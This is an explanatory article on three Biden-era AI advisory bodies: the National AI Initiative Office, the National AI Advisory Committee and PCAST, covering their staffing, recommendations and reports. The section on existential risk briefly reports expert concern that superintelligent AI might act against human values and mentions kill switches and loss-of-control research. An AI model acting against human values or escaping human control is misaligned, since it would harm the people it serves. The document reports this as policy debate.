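# Biden-era advisory bodies on AI: the National AI Advisory Committee, the President's science council and the National AI Initiative Office

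## How the three bodies were set up, and the Initiative Office after Lynne Parker

Under President Biden, from January 2021 to January 2025, three standing bodies advised the White House on artificial intelligence (AI) or coordinated the government's own work on it. The National AI Initiative Office (the Initiative Office, or NAIIO in most documents) was a small staff unit within the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House's science office since 1976. OSTP also oversaw the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a general science council that took up AI as one subject among many. The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) brought together experts from companies, universities and civil society. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, administered it.

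| Body | Legal basis | Who appoints | Whom it serves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initiative Office | Initiative Act, in force January 1, 2021 | The OSTP director chooses the office's director | Federal agencies, and the committees it supports |
| NAIAC | Initiative Act | The Secretary of Commerce | The President and the Initiative Office |
| PCAST | Executive order of January 27, 2021 | The President | The President |

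### What the law provides

Congress created the Initiative Office and NAIAC together in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 (the Initiative Act), a division of the defense authorisation bill for fiscal 2021. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) lists four aims: keeping the American lead in AI research, leading the world in trustworthy AI, preparing the workforce, and coordinating research among the civilian agencies, the military and the intelligence services. The initiative expires on January 1, 2031, unless Congress extends it. Reauthorisation was before Congress when the House Science Committee published *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the charter for a hearing that January.

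Before setting up NAIAC, the Secretary of Commerce had to consult six other officials, among them the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* lists thirteen subjects for the committee to advise on, including American competitiveness, the balance of federal funding, accountability, legal rights and "progress toward artificial general intelligence". A separate subcommittee advises the President on AI in law enforcement. Congress wanted a first report within a year of the Act, by the start of 2022, but the committee missed that deadline and did not hold its first meeting until May 2022.

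NAIAC and PCAST both work under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), the general law on panels of outsiders who advise the executive branch. A FACA committee must have a charter, announce its meetings, generally open them to the public, accept written comments and make its papers available. It can only make recommendations, which the President or the official who receives them may ignore. FACA committees lapse after two years unless renewed. Congress exempted NAIAC from that rule, but PCAST continues only if each president chooses to keep it.

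The Initiative Office is a different sort of thing. Its people are government staff, so FACA does not apply to it, and its job is coordination rather than independent advice. The U.S. Code gives its director four duties:

- technical and administrative support for NAIAC and for an interagency committee of officials from the agencies that fund or use AI;
- acting as the government's point of contact on federal AI activities, for agencies, industry, universities, states and others;
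- regular public outreach, including to civil rights and disability rights organisations;
- promoting access to the technologies, good practice and expertise that come out of the initiative.

None of these duties lets the office give orders to agencies or move their money. An office like this gets results through persuasion, knowing who is doing what, and drafting documents that agencies agree to sign. Its staffing therefore matters more than that of a regulator with legal powers.

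### Who ran the office

The Trump White House opened the office in January 2021, "just days before the current administration ends", as ITPro's *White House launches AI Initiative Office* put it. The founding director was Lynne Parker, a computer scientist from the University of Tennessee who had been a deputy U.S. chief technology officer since 2019. Parker stayed on under Biden and left in August 2022. FedScoop's *White House Deputy CTO and National AI Director Lynne Parker*, a report from a trade outlet on government technology, said that no successor was in sight. It also carried OSTP's explanation. The university had lent Parker to the White House for four years under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities, states and some nonprofits place their people in federal jobs for a time, and the loan was over. (Parker came back to the subject: in December 2024 president-elect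 Trump chose her as PCAST's executive director, according to Axios' *Trump names picks for key science and AI posts* (2024).)

The office published no minutes or membership roll, so its history after Parker has to come from staff lists, biographies and the trade press, which do not fully agree.

Mark Latonero joined the office next, moving from NIST to become deputy director around the start of February 2023. A week earlier, NIST had published its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance on finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. The deputy position was new, as Dille reported for the trade outlet MeriTalk, and Latonero held it on detail, meaning that NIST remained his permanent employer.

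At about the same time, OSTP made Deirdre Mulligan, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, deputy U.S. chief technology officer for policy. The news came out in March 2023, though FedScoop later dated the appointment to February. Mulligan took over Parker's post as deputy chief technology officer, but not her other job as director of the Initiative Office. FedScoop's *Deirdre Mulligan appointed White House deputy chief technology officer for policy* and a similar item in MeriTalk both reported that she was succeeding Parker, which could suggest that she took both jobs, but they describe her as principal adviser to the Initiative Office.

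The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Year 1 Report*, published in May 2023, is better evidence. It describes the directorship as vacant since August 2022. The committee can hardly have overlooked Mulligan, since the report thanks her by name for sharing her insights.

Later in 2023, Alexander Macgillivray resigned as principal deputy chief technology officer and Mulligan took his place, according to FedScoop's *U.S. Principal Deputy CTO Alexander Macgillivray departs*. This promotion also had nothing to do with Parker. In a February 2024 speech, *Keynote With The White House's Deirdre Mulligan*, Mulligan (2024) called Macgillivray "my predecessor".

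The first recorded successor to Parker is Wade Shen, an AI researcher who had managed programmes at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The White House's *OSTP Staff as of October 2, 2023* (2023) lists Shen as director of the office and senior adviser to OSTP's director, with Latonero still the deputy and Mulligan only as principal deputy chief technology officer. Shen must therefore have started between spring 2023 and October 2, and the office went without a director for at least eight months and at most fourteen. The gap was badly timed, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and over the following months AI turned from a specialist subject into a concern of the whole White House.

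Mulligan eventually became director. An undated page on OSTP's Technology team, preserved in the archived White House site, lists that title alongside her chief technology officer title, as does the Knight First Amendment Institute's later biography, *Deirdre K. Mulligan*. She took over from Shen sometime after October 2, 2023, but the date is hard to narrow further because her bylines in February and June 2024 mention only the chief technology officer title.

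The archived page omits one director, Karen Kornbluh, a former ambassador to the OECD. She served until January 2025 as both principal deputy chief technology officer and head of the AI office, according to a speaker's biography, Silicon Flatirons' *Amb. Karen Kornbluh*. A jobs column in Axios (2025) gives the same two titles. Mulligan was still principal deputy when he signed a post on the government's technology hiring on June 14, 2024, so Kornbluh took over after that. She probably did so before late October, when Berkeley News' *White House issues new directive on the ethical use of AI* (2024) referred to Mulligan's time at OSTP in the past tense, but a single line in a news summary is weak evidence for the date.

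The office had four directors in four years, and all of them held another title at the same time. Mulligan and Kornbluh's other job, principal deputy, was the bigger one because it involved leading OSTP's whole Technology team in the absence of a Senate-confirmed chief technology officer.

### Staff and money

For most of its life up to spring 2023, the office ran on the equivalent of three full-time employees, all on detail from other agencies, and nine advisers in total. These figures come from NAIAC, which was not neutral, because the Act makes the office responsible for supporting the committee and the same NAIAC report called on the President to fill and fund the office. But the Congressional Research Service, which does non-partisan research for members of Congress, repeated the figures without disputing them. Its *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2023) also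 reports that the Initiative Office had no budget.

Other offices of the same type did have budgets. In fiscal 2020 the coordination office for nanotechnology spent $2.9 million, the one for computing research $4.4 million and the one for climate research $8.1 million, all from contributions by the participating agencies. Under the Initiative Act, OSTP was to arrange similar funding for the AI office by estimating each year what it needed, agreeing with the agencies on who would pay what, and sending the result to Congress with the President's budget. For fiscal 2023 OSTP sent Congress a joint document on computing and AI research, which it described as meeting the office's obligation to report on its budget and programmes, but the document did not include the estimate.

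NAIAC also noted that the Initiative Act authorised more than $1 billion for fiscal 2021, with rising sums afterwards, and that Congress had not fully appropriated the money. An authorisation only permits spending, and agencies get the money when a later appropriations act provides it. Full appropriation would have helped NIST, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy, the agencies the money was meant for, carry out the Act. It would not in itself have paid for any permanent posts in the Initiative Office.

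Borrowed staff are normal at OSTP. In October 2022 its staff list had 136 names, while its own budget for the fiscal year just ended had covered 26 full-time posts. According to the Congressional Research Service, the practice helps by bringing in people with current technical knowledge and contacts in the agencies they came from. But it also has drawbacks for an office whose whole purpose is coordination.

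The most obvious problem with relying on detailees was turnover. A detail is a temporary loan from another agency, and when it ends, the office loses that person's knowledge of how the other agencies work. After Parker's detail ended, the directorship sat vacant. Latonero later returned to the Commerce Department to work at its AI Safety Institute. The office had few or no career staff to carry the work over from one director to the next.

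Another drawback is that the office depends on the agencies that lend it staff. The home agency usually keeps paying a detailee's salary, so an agency that needs its AI specialists has good reason not to lend the senior ones. The Congressional Research Service also warns that a detailee may steer policy toward the home agency's interests. There is no sign that this happened in the Initiative Office, but other agencies may still suspect it, and that would hurt an office that works by persuasion.

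Senate-confirmed officials sometimes carry more weight in negotiations between agencies, but nobody in the Initiative Office or above it in the Technology team was Senate-confirmed. As of June 2023, President Biden had not nominated anyone for chief technology officer.

### What the office produced

The office's output in the months without a director was surprisingly good. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a senior policy adviser there for a little over two years, handled much of it. In December 2023 NSF, where she already worked by then, made her special assistant to its director for AI. It credited her with co-chairing the task force on a national AI research resource, overseeing the 2023 update of the federal AI research plan, and leading work on a strategy for privacy-enhancing technologies (methods for analysing data without exposing the people in it). An employer's announcement is bound to be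 generous, and dozens of officials from other agencies contributed to each of these. But the task force finished in January 2023 and the research plan came out in May 2023, both after Parker had left and before there is any record of Shen. NAIAC had warned that the office could not keep up its output without more people. That warning looks premature for producing documents, but it seems better founded for getting agencies to act on them.

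The Initiative Act also created the task force. Congress asked NSF and OSTP to study whether the country should have a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared supply of computing power, data and models for researchers who could not afford their own, and to propose how to build it. The task force's twelve members, four each from government, universities and private organisations, recommended going ahead and estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years.

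The research plan, in full the *National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan: 2023 Update*, was the third of its line. The Obama White House published the original in October 2016, with seven priorities for federal research:

1. long-term investment in basic AI research;
2. better ways for people and AI systems to work together;
3. the ethical, legal and social effects of AI;
4. safety and security;
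5. shared datasets and testing environments;
6. standards and benchmarks;
7. a clearer picture of the research workforce.

The Trump White House kept all seven strategies in 2019 and added an eighth, on partnerships with industry and universities. Biden's 2023 plan kept those eight and added a ninth, on international collaboration in research. The plan sets priorities for agencies' research funding but provides no money itself. It changed little over three administrations, which suggests that federal AI research was one of the less partisan parts of AI policy. The 2023 plan is therefore weak evidence of anything distinctive in Biden's policy.

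On May 23, 2023, OSTP, which housed the Initiative Office, asked the public for comments to help it write a more ambitious document, a "National AI Strategy". The request had 29 questions, according to *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, a June briefing by the law firm Mintz, which groups them under five headings: rights, safety and national security; equity and civil rights; democracy and civic participation; growth and jobs; and public services. Comments were due by July 7. OSTP also promised to draw on five earlier rounds of comments, on subjects from biometric technology to the automated surveillance of workers, so that nobody would have to submit the same material again. Mintz expected the Initiative Office to coordinate the strategy once it was written, but doubted that the office had the money and organisation to do so.

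The strategy apparently never appeared, and the administration left office in January 2025 without publishing a document of that name. It did issue two other large texts on AI. Executive Order 14110, signed by Biden on October 30, 2023, gave federal agencies a long list of tasks with deadlines. Its subjects overlap heavily with the five headings, and the comments may well have fed into it, but an order to agencies is not the "whole-of-society approach" that OSTP had advertised. The second text was the national security memorandum on AI of October 2024. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as setting out a comprehensive strategy toward the technology. But that strategy covers defence and intelligence, while most of OSTP's 29 questions had been about civilian life.

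According to Kornbluh's biography at Silicon Flatirons, she led the implementation of the executive order, a larger task than any of the office's four statutory duties. But the order made a new White House AI Council responsible for coordinating agencies' AI policies. The council consisted of cabinet members and senior presidential staff, who had the rank that the Initiative Office had always lacked.

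## The National AI Advisory Committee: members, working method and recommendations

The Initiative Office, which was short of people, supported the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. The Commerce Department asked for nominations to the committee in September 2021 and received 487 by the October deadline, according to the committee. On April 14, 2022, the department appointed 27 people, most of whom would serve unpaid for three years. The chair was Miriam Vogel, who runs EqualAI, a nonprofit that works against bias in AI. The vice chair was James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google.

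### Members

The table counts members by their main employer. The figures for April 2022 come from NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*, and those for May 2024 from NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024).

| Sector | April 2022 | May 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI and technology companies | 12 | 11 |
| Software trade association (BSA) | 1 | 1 |
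| Universities | 7 | 6 |
| Other nonprofits and civil society | 6 | 4 |
| Unions | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 27 | 23 |

The companies included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, NVIDIA, Anthropic, which develops large AI models, and Credo AI, a startup that sells tools for governing AI. The one union member, Amanda Ballantyne, directed the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. If the trade association counts as industry, industry held 13 of the 27 seats at the start and 12 of 23 two years later. Its share rose from just under half to just over half because three of the four people who left came from outside industry. Zoë Baird of the Markle Foundation left first, in October 2022, to take a job at the Commerce Department.

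In 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce added four more:

- Aneesh Chopra of the company Arcadia, the first U.S. chief technology officer;
- Christopher Howard, chief operating officer of Arizona State University;
- Angie Cooper of Heartland Forward, who had earlier worked on public policy for Walmart;
- Beth Cobert, a former president of the Markle Foundation and former acting head of the federal personnel office.

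Candidates had to certify that they were not registered lobbyists or foreign agents, and to disclose their finances. Members must stay out of discussions and votes on matters in which they, their spouse or their employer has a financial interest, unless an exception or waiver applies. These rules address particular conflicts but can't do much about more general ones, such as an executive's preference for voluntary standards over regulation. Still, a member's employer is only a rough guide to their views, as one of the four members who dissented from the first report ran an AI company.

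### How the committee made its advice

The version of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* filed in September 2024 provides for 9 to 35 members and at least two meetings a year. A NIST employee approves every meeting and agenda. The committee can act only if a majority of the members without a conflict of interest in the matter are present, or half of them if the committee has an even number of members. NIST estimated the annual cost at $750,000 plus the time of two full-time staff.

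Small working groups did the drafting. The five groups in the first year covered trustworthy AI, research, the workforce, competitiveness and international cooperation, and each member joined two. The groups invited outside experts to speak in public, most of them at a meeting at Stanford in October 2022 that had a panel on each group's subject. At the next meeting, in North Carolina in February 2023, members began discussing which proposals to put in their report. On April 25 the whole committee reviewed a draft in public at the Commerce Department. Vogel described these steps the next day at an event recorded in Brookings' *The Future of AI* (2023).

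The committee's first approach, a single report after a year's work, proved too slow. At the April 2023 meeting, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo asked for ways to prevent harm "this week, next month, three months, six months", as quoted in Nextgov's *President's AI advisory committee says the government needs clearer leadership*. In its second year the committee reorganised its working groups, held public sessions nearly every month and published short documents on single subjects. In June 2023 it held four briefings with civil rights groups, unions and organisations such as Black in AI and Queer in AI.

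The short documents differ in standing. In a recommendation, the committee asks the President or federal agencies to act. Findings set out what the committee learned, usually from a briefing, and statements declare its position. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025) lists the committee's published work, including 19 documents with recommendations, dated from August 2023 to September 2024, and another 14 under the heading "non-decisional", among them findings, statements and records of proceedings. NIST also files the Year 1 report under that heading, even though the report recommends 24 separate actions.

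### The Year 1 report

The committee published its first report in May 2023 and arranged the 24 actions under 14 objectives and four themes.

| Theme | Objectives | Actions | Example of an action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trustworthy AI | 5 | 10 | More resources for enforcing civil rights law where AI is involved |
| Research and development | 3 | 3 | Build the NAIRR, the shared research resource |
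| Workforce | 2 | 6 | Lower immigration barriers for technology workers |
| International cooperation | 4 | 5 | Promote NIST's AI Risk Management Framework abroad |

The most detailed proposals concern the White House. The committee wanted the President and OSTP to appoint a director of the Initiative Office immediately, along with a U.S. chief technology officer. It also asked for at least six full-time employees in the office, double the usual number, all of them permanent staff with experience in AI governance and coordination between agencies.

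The committee next recommended a new post, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, who would put the government's principles for trustworthy AI into practice across agencies, keep their strategies consistent and decide whether more of them needed a Chief AI Officer. The Year 1 report suggests that the post could sit in either the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) or the Initiative Office. OMB reviews agencies' budgets and issues instructions to them, whereas the Initiative Office could only persuade. The committee thus left open how much power the officer would have.

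The committee also proposed an Emerging Technology Council at the most senior level, perhaps chaired by the Vice President and including cabinet secretaries. The council would give equal weight to civil rights, the economy and national security, and would close gaps between existing bodies such as the National Security Council and OSTP without replacing them. It could serve until OSTP and the Initiative Office had enough staff to do the work, or work alongside both permanently. The committee presented these ideas as alternatives because the right structure depended on how the White House worked internally. This was reasonable for outsiders, but it made it easier to accept only part of the advice.

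The committee recommended an executive order telling at least three agencies to try out the AI Risk Management Framework and report what they had learned within a year. OMB, the Initiative Office or another body would then judge whether to extend it. The committee also suggested that agencies use government purchasing to spread the framework, by checking that their contractors had adopted it or something similar.

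The committee also wanted every agency to have a senior official responsible for AI, either a new Chief AI Officer or an existing technology chief given the added duties. The evidence for this was strong. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who sat on the committee, had checked whether agencies were obeying earlier laws and orders on AI. Of 40 major agencies, 36 had not published the required plan for regulating AI. Of 23 large agencies known to use AI, 13 had not published the required list of their uses. An agency with no one in charge of AI could easily miss such deadlines, though the figures alone do not prove that this was the cause.

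Some of the workforce proposals were far more ambitious, including a degree-granting digital service academy modelled on the military academies, with a first class of 500 students who would owe the government five years of work.

### Shorter recommendations, 2023 and 2024

Much of the committee's later advice was about tracking what AI did once people were using it. In October 2023 the committee proposed a rapid response team, sponsored by several agencies, whose duties would include monitoring risks and working with industry and academia. NAIAC's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023) cites the government's cybersecurity arrangements as a useful model.

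In November 2023, the committee proposed that the government pilot an adverse event reporting system, through which developers, organisations that deploy AI and ordinary users could report harm after a product's release. Medical regulators use similar systems to collect reports of side effects that trials may have missed. The committee argued that officials did not understand the emerging risks of advanced models well enough to regulate them. Adverse event reports can't show how common a harm is unless someone also knows how much people use the product, but they can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) also argues for such a system and adds that it need not require a new agency or massive spending, since the government could start small and expand it.

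In December 2023, the committee urged the government to establish the AI Safety Institute inside NIST and have it lead on measuring and evaluating AI systems. NIST had already launched the institute in November, so the committee was advising on how to carry out a decision and did not originate the idea.

Other recommendations from these months covered government purchasing of AI, public education about AI, and job prospects for older workers, veterans and caregivers. One covered generative AI "away from the frontier", meaning widely available models less advanced than the newest ones. The committee advised the government to encourage companies using such models to assess their risks voluntarily.

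Vogel approved the creation of the Law Enforcement Subcommittee in May 2022, but its members were not in place until April 2023 and began work that August. The ten members included an assistant police chief from Miami, a deputy project director at the American Civil Liberties Union, and executives of Palantir and Rank One Computing, which sell technology to police forces. Under the charter, the subcommittee cannot advise the President directly, and the full committee must first debate and agree to its recommendations.

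The subcommittee's first proposals, dated February 2024, concerned the lists of AI uses that a 2020 executive order requires agencies to publish. The order leaves out AI built into common commercial products, such as word processors, and lets agencies withhold sensitive law enforcement information. The subcommittee wanted to narrow both exemptions. If agencies read either one broadly, the public would learn least about the uses of AI that can lead to someone's arrest. An agency could leave out a powerful tool because many customers buy it, or withhold almost anything its investigators use.

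Another February proposal would require agencies to publish their policies for using high-risk AI. In May the committee also proposed public summary reports on how agencies use such systems. In September it issued advice on testing law enforcement tools in the field.

### Existential risk and AI safety

In October 2023 the committee took a position on existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023) states in two sentences, without giving reasons, that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks" or crowd out discussion of AI's benefits.

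Some of its thinking appears in *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), a longer set of NAIAC findings from the same month. The findings drew on a briefing that August by Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prominent AI researchers who have warned about catastrophic risk, and Francesca Rossi of IBM. They distinguish near-term risks that people already experience, such as discrimination, surveillance and job losses, from long-term ones, including superintelligent AI that acts against human values. They note that experts disagree about whether any of the risks are existential, how likely they are and when they might arrive, and they treat long-term risks as inherently more uncertain because the harms have not happened yet. They also describe many catastrophic risks as extreme versions of familiar problems, such as misuse or unintended consequences.

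This supports the first sentence of the statement, since uncertainty about the future is no reason to neglect present harm. But the statement is one-sided because it warns against letting existential risk distract from other subjects and not against the reverse. An uncertain risk may still deserve a lot of attention if the harm would be large enough. The findings give extreme risks more weight than the statement does. They list measures from experts that include "kill switches", licensing of some systems and classified research on loss of control.

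The committee also heard from people who put catastrophic risk first. Larsen (2023), director of the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, wrote to it on October 18 about what AI systems might do within three to ten years. Center for AI Policy's *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023) points out that artificial general intelligence is one of the committee's statutory subjects. None of the 33 titles on NIST's list mentions it.

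By May 2024 the committee had a more balanced position on safety. It had heard from fifteen experts at two panels in March, and six members then drafted NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024), which a quorum approved. Their main finding was that safety covers both weak and powerful systems, both near-term and long-term risks, and harms from biased decisions to help with chemical or biological weapons. They warned against concentrating on any one of these at the expense of the others, a warning that applies equally to people who care only about present harms and people who care only about extinction.

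However, the document calls the evidence for potentially catastrophic risks "for now, largely speculative", citing two of the fifteen experts, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Suresh Venkatasubramanian. Neither Bengio nor Russell was on the March panels. The committee still recommended more research and said that the AI Safety Institute should study long-term risks and advanced models alongside more ordinary failures.

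The other findings concern gaps in research and testing. Safety made up about two percent of AI research, according to a Georgetown University estimate. A review by Laura Weidinger and colleagues had found that 86 percent of evaluations of generative AI tested what a system could do, rather than how people used it or how it affected society. The committee therefore asked the government to fund tests with real users, studies of social effects and technical audits, through agencies including NIST, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health.

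### Disagreements over rights, process and industry

The sharpest criticism of the Year 1 report came from four of the committee members who wrote it: Ballantyne, Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society, Liz O'Sullivan of the AI risk company Vera, and the law professor Frank Pasquale. They welcomed many of the recommendations but had wanted the committee to base its work on civil and human rights, using the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* that OSTP had published in October 2022. They called the report's references to the Blueprint "insufficient".

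Their statement appeared in the report and separately as Data & Society's *Member Perspective*, with a notice that they spoke only for themselves. They asked Congress for legislation, starting with data privacy, and called for public-interest audits, ways for people to get redress, and protection for workers hired, monitored and fired by algorithms. They also criticised the report for leaving out AI in criminal justice.

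The dissent suggests a wider disagreement over principles than there was. The introduction to the Year 1 report lists core beliefs that closely match the Blueprint's five principles: safe systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice that a system is in use, and a human alternative. The dispute was about how to put them into practice. Most of the report's advice concerned posts, budgets and a voluntary framework for managing risk, while the dissenters wanted rights that people could enforce.

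One possible defence is that Congress had asked the committee to advise the President, who cannot pass a privacy law. Vogel described the audience that narrowly at Brookings. But the committee also wrote that its report was for members of Congress, and several of the actions it recommended needed money from Congress.

The committee did not publish a point-by-point reply to the dissenters, but it moved some way toward their position. In the report's opening letter, it acknowledged that criminal justice was missing and pointed to the new subcommittee. After the civil rights briefings of June 2023, it recommended in October that agencies use the AI Risk Management Framework in a way that respects rights, define algorithmic discrimination in their own fields and acquire the technical skill to act against it. Haven became one of three chairs of a working group on safety, trust and rights.

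The committee's most persistent outside critic was the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a Washington nonprofit. In October 2022 it accused the committee of breaking FACA by failing to post meeting records and public comments. It complained that members had answered none of the more than 20 questions the public submitted for an open meeting, and that the law enforcement subcommittee still did not exist. It also objected to a no-bid contract NIST had given the Institute for Defense Analyses for work that included drafting the committee's reports.

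Some of this criticism had an effect. After CAIDP's letter, the comments for the October meeting went online, though there were only four, two of them from CAIDP's own people. The subcommittee got its members the following April. The contract left final approval with the committee, and the Year 1 report credits the working groups with developing its content. Unpaid members with other jobs need help with drafting, but it was fair of CAIDP to ask NIST why it chose an outside contractor.

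CAIDP's complaint about consultation was stronger. In a March 2023 letter, it asked the committee to let the public comment on its draft recommendations (CAIDP, 2023). The NAIRR task force had taken comments on its interim report for about five weeks and received 24 responses. NAIAC released its draft on the day of the April meeting and published the final version in May, which left outsiders little time to influence it.

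CAIDP's letter did not object to the number of members from companies. The dissenters came closer to that objection when they wrote that the country should put civil and human rights "over corporate concerns". Vogel held that members served as individuals and did not represent their employers. The committee's output gives some support to both sides. The committee asked for more civil rights enforcement and for public reporting of harm, neither of which is an obvious industry priority, but most of what it asked of companies was voluntary.

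## The science council's working group on generative AI and its 2024 report

PCAST, the President's science council, announced a working group on generative AI on May 13, 2023, around the time NAIAC published its first report. Generative AI systems produce text, images or other material in response to a prompt. President Biden had met the council on April 4 and told its members that technology companies had a responsibility "to make sure their products are safe before making them public". His remarks appear in *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) and Generative AI*, a web page where the nonprofit CAIDP followed the council's work.

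Two members of the council led the group: Laura Greene, a physicist at Florida State University and chief scientist of the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. Three more came from universities: Jon Levin, dean of Stanford's business school; Saul Perlmutter, a physicist at Berkeley; and William Press, who works on computing and biology at the University of Texas at Austin. The other four worked for technology companies: William Dally, chief scientist of NVIDIA; Lisa Su, chief executive of AMD; Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft; and Phil Venables, head of information security at Google Cloud. John Banovetz, an executive at the manufacturer 3M, had joined by April 2024.

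Companies therefore employed half of the group, compared with six of the 28 members of the full council. NVIDIA and AMD sell the chips that AI systems run on, and Microsoft and Google sell AI and the computing power behind it, so all four had money at stake in federal AI policy. This does not seem to have drawn much criticism at the time. CAIDP, which had attacked NAIAC on several counts, wrote to PCAST the day after the launch, but the excerpts it published do not mention the industry members. CAIDP asked for meaningful responses to public proposals and asked the group not to frame benefits and harms in terms of "balancing." PCAST had warned in its announcement that it could not commit to answering every submission.

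The watchdog Revolving Door Project later criticized President Trump's industry-heavy council, contrasting it with earlier councils of "doctors, accomplished academics, and research scientists". That description roughly fits Biden's council as a whole, but not its working group on generative AI.

### From deepfakes to scientific research

Tao announced that the group would begin with ways to counter AI-generated disinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) without sacrificing free speech or the public's contact with elected officials. A post on the forum LessWrong, *PCAST Working Group on Generative AI Invites Public Input*, quoted the announcement and raised the question of whether existential risk might come up as well.

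PCAST put five questions to the public, with answers due by August 1, 2023:

- How can people get trustworthy information and check that a recording comes from its claimed source?
- How should the country deal with malicious use of AI to manipulate citizens' beliefs?
- Which technologies, policies and infrastructure could detect and counter AI-generated disinformation?
- How can the public's messages to elected representatives avoid being lost in "AI-generated noise"?
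- How can everyone, leaders included, learn to recognise fakes and impersonation?

Public Citizen (2023), a consumer advocacy group, answered all five questions and warned of "very serious threats to democratic integrity". The Leadership Conference and ADL (2023), two civil rights organisations, made a joint submission, and the American Statistical Association submitted its *Response to the White House's Council of Advisors* (2023).

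On May 19, the council held two public panels in San Diego, one on AI's effects on society and one on AI in science. The minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023), summarise the six talks. Sarah Kreps, who studies government at Cornell, addressed the group's questions most directly. Kreps's team had used an earlier version of ChatGPT to write letters on guns, health and schools, and sent them to members of Congress and 7,200 state legislators. Few replied, so it is hard to say whether the letters fooled anyone. But in other experiments, most people could not tell AI-written text from human writing, and Kreps feared that people might stop believing anything they read.

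The economist Daron Acemoglu of MIT worried instead that AI would widen inequality by automating jobs without creating new tasks for the people who lost them. He thought changing the industry's direction would take a "significant regulatory shock." Sendhil Mullainathan of the University of Chicago wanted research on how to evaluate generative models, which can invent citations and even scandals.

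The science panel's topics were closer to what PCAST eventually wrote about. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, described AlphaFold, which had predicted the structures of all 200 million known proteins. Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and NVIDIA reported weather forecasts about 45,000 times faster than those from existing models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford spoke about AI that assists people and its tendency to amplify their biases.

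Members of the council briefed Biden on AI in September 2023, according to a photo caption in *PCAST Backs Use of AI to Accelerate Scientific Research* (McKenzie 2024). On October 30, Executive Order 14110 called for the council to report on how AI could help researchers work on major societal and global problems. The order assigned AI's wider effects to other bodies, including the Commerce Department, which was to report on how to authenticate and label AI-made content. The working group dropped "generative" from its name.

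The disinformation work apparently ended without a publication, although the group had made some progress. PCAST's *Supercharging Research* slides (2024), prepared for the meeting that approved the report, list 21 people the group had consulted. Five of them worked on deepfakes or on proving where media come from, including Hany Farid of Berkeley and Andy Parsons of Adobe, and another five were NAIAC members. But the slides also say that the report does not cover AI's effects outside scientific research, and PCAST's *Press Releases* lists nothing on disinformation. Leaving the subject to the Commerce Department avoided duplication, but it also meant that PCAST never publicly answered the questions it had asked, even though CAIDP had told it at the start that a call for comments "should not be treated lightly".

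### The argument of *Supercharging Research*

The council approved the report unanimously on April 23, 2024, at a one-hour online meeting, and published it on April 29. PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024) begins with four ways of doing science: experiment, theory, computer simulation and, more recently, searching large data sets for patterns. Experiments are slow and expensive, there may be too many candidate theories for people to examine, simulations need enormous computing power, and data are often incomplete or noisy. PCAST argued that AI could ease these problems, and gave examples from materials, chips, climate, physics, social science and the life sciences.

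Materials science is the clearest example. Researchers had found the existing superconductors (materials that carry electricity with little or no loss) by trial and error, never by prediction. AI could narrow the candidates so that laboratories tested fewer bad ones. Companies had already used it to design millions of materials, of which nearly half a million looked stable enough that someone might be able to make them.

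The minutes of the council's meeting, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), record Tao crediting AI with predicting millions of stable materials, several times the report's figure. Greene, who works on such materials, said that nobody in her specialty believed DeepMind's discoveries would help identify new ones. The published chapter on materials does not include that doubt.

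The gains were easier to measure in chip design. Each new generation of chips requires manufacturers to redesign a library of thousands of standard building blocks, which can take about 80 person-months. NVCell2, an AI tool from NVIDIA, had cut that effort by a factor of more than a thousand. Dally works at NVIDIA, though the chapter does not mention the company. PCAST expected AI to make chip designers perhaps ten times as productive.

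The report described an AI model that could forecast global weather a week ahead in seconds, about as accurately as traditional models. The AI model used a coarser grid than the National Weather Service's main model (31 kilometres against 13), and it still needed a traditional model to supply the starting conditions. PCAST sensibly concluded that the two kinds of model would complement each other. It also predicted that being caught off guard by extreme weather "will become a thing of the past", but its evidence came nowhere near supporting that.

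The report's vision has three parts: shared AI resources, responsible use, and the "empowerment of human scientists". PCAST used "empowerment" to mean that AI would take on coding, literature reviews, first drafts and repetitive laboratory work, while people chose the problems and judged the results. A scientist might direct a network of AI assistants. PCAST considered expert supervision of automated laboratories essential "for decades to come", and wanted young scientists to keep doing some research without AI. It admitted in a footnote that faster writing might lead to more papers without saving anyone time.

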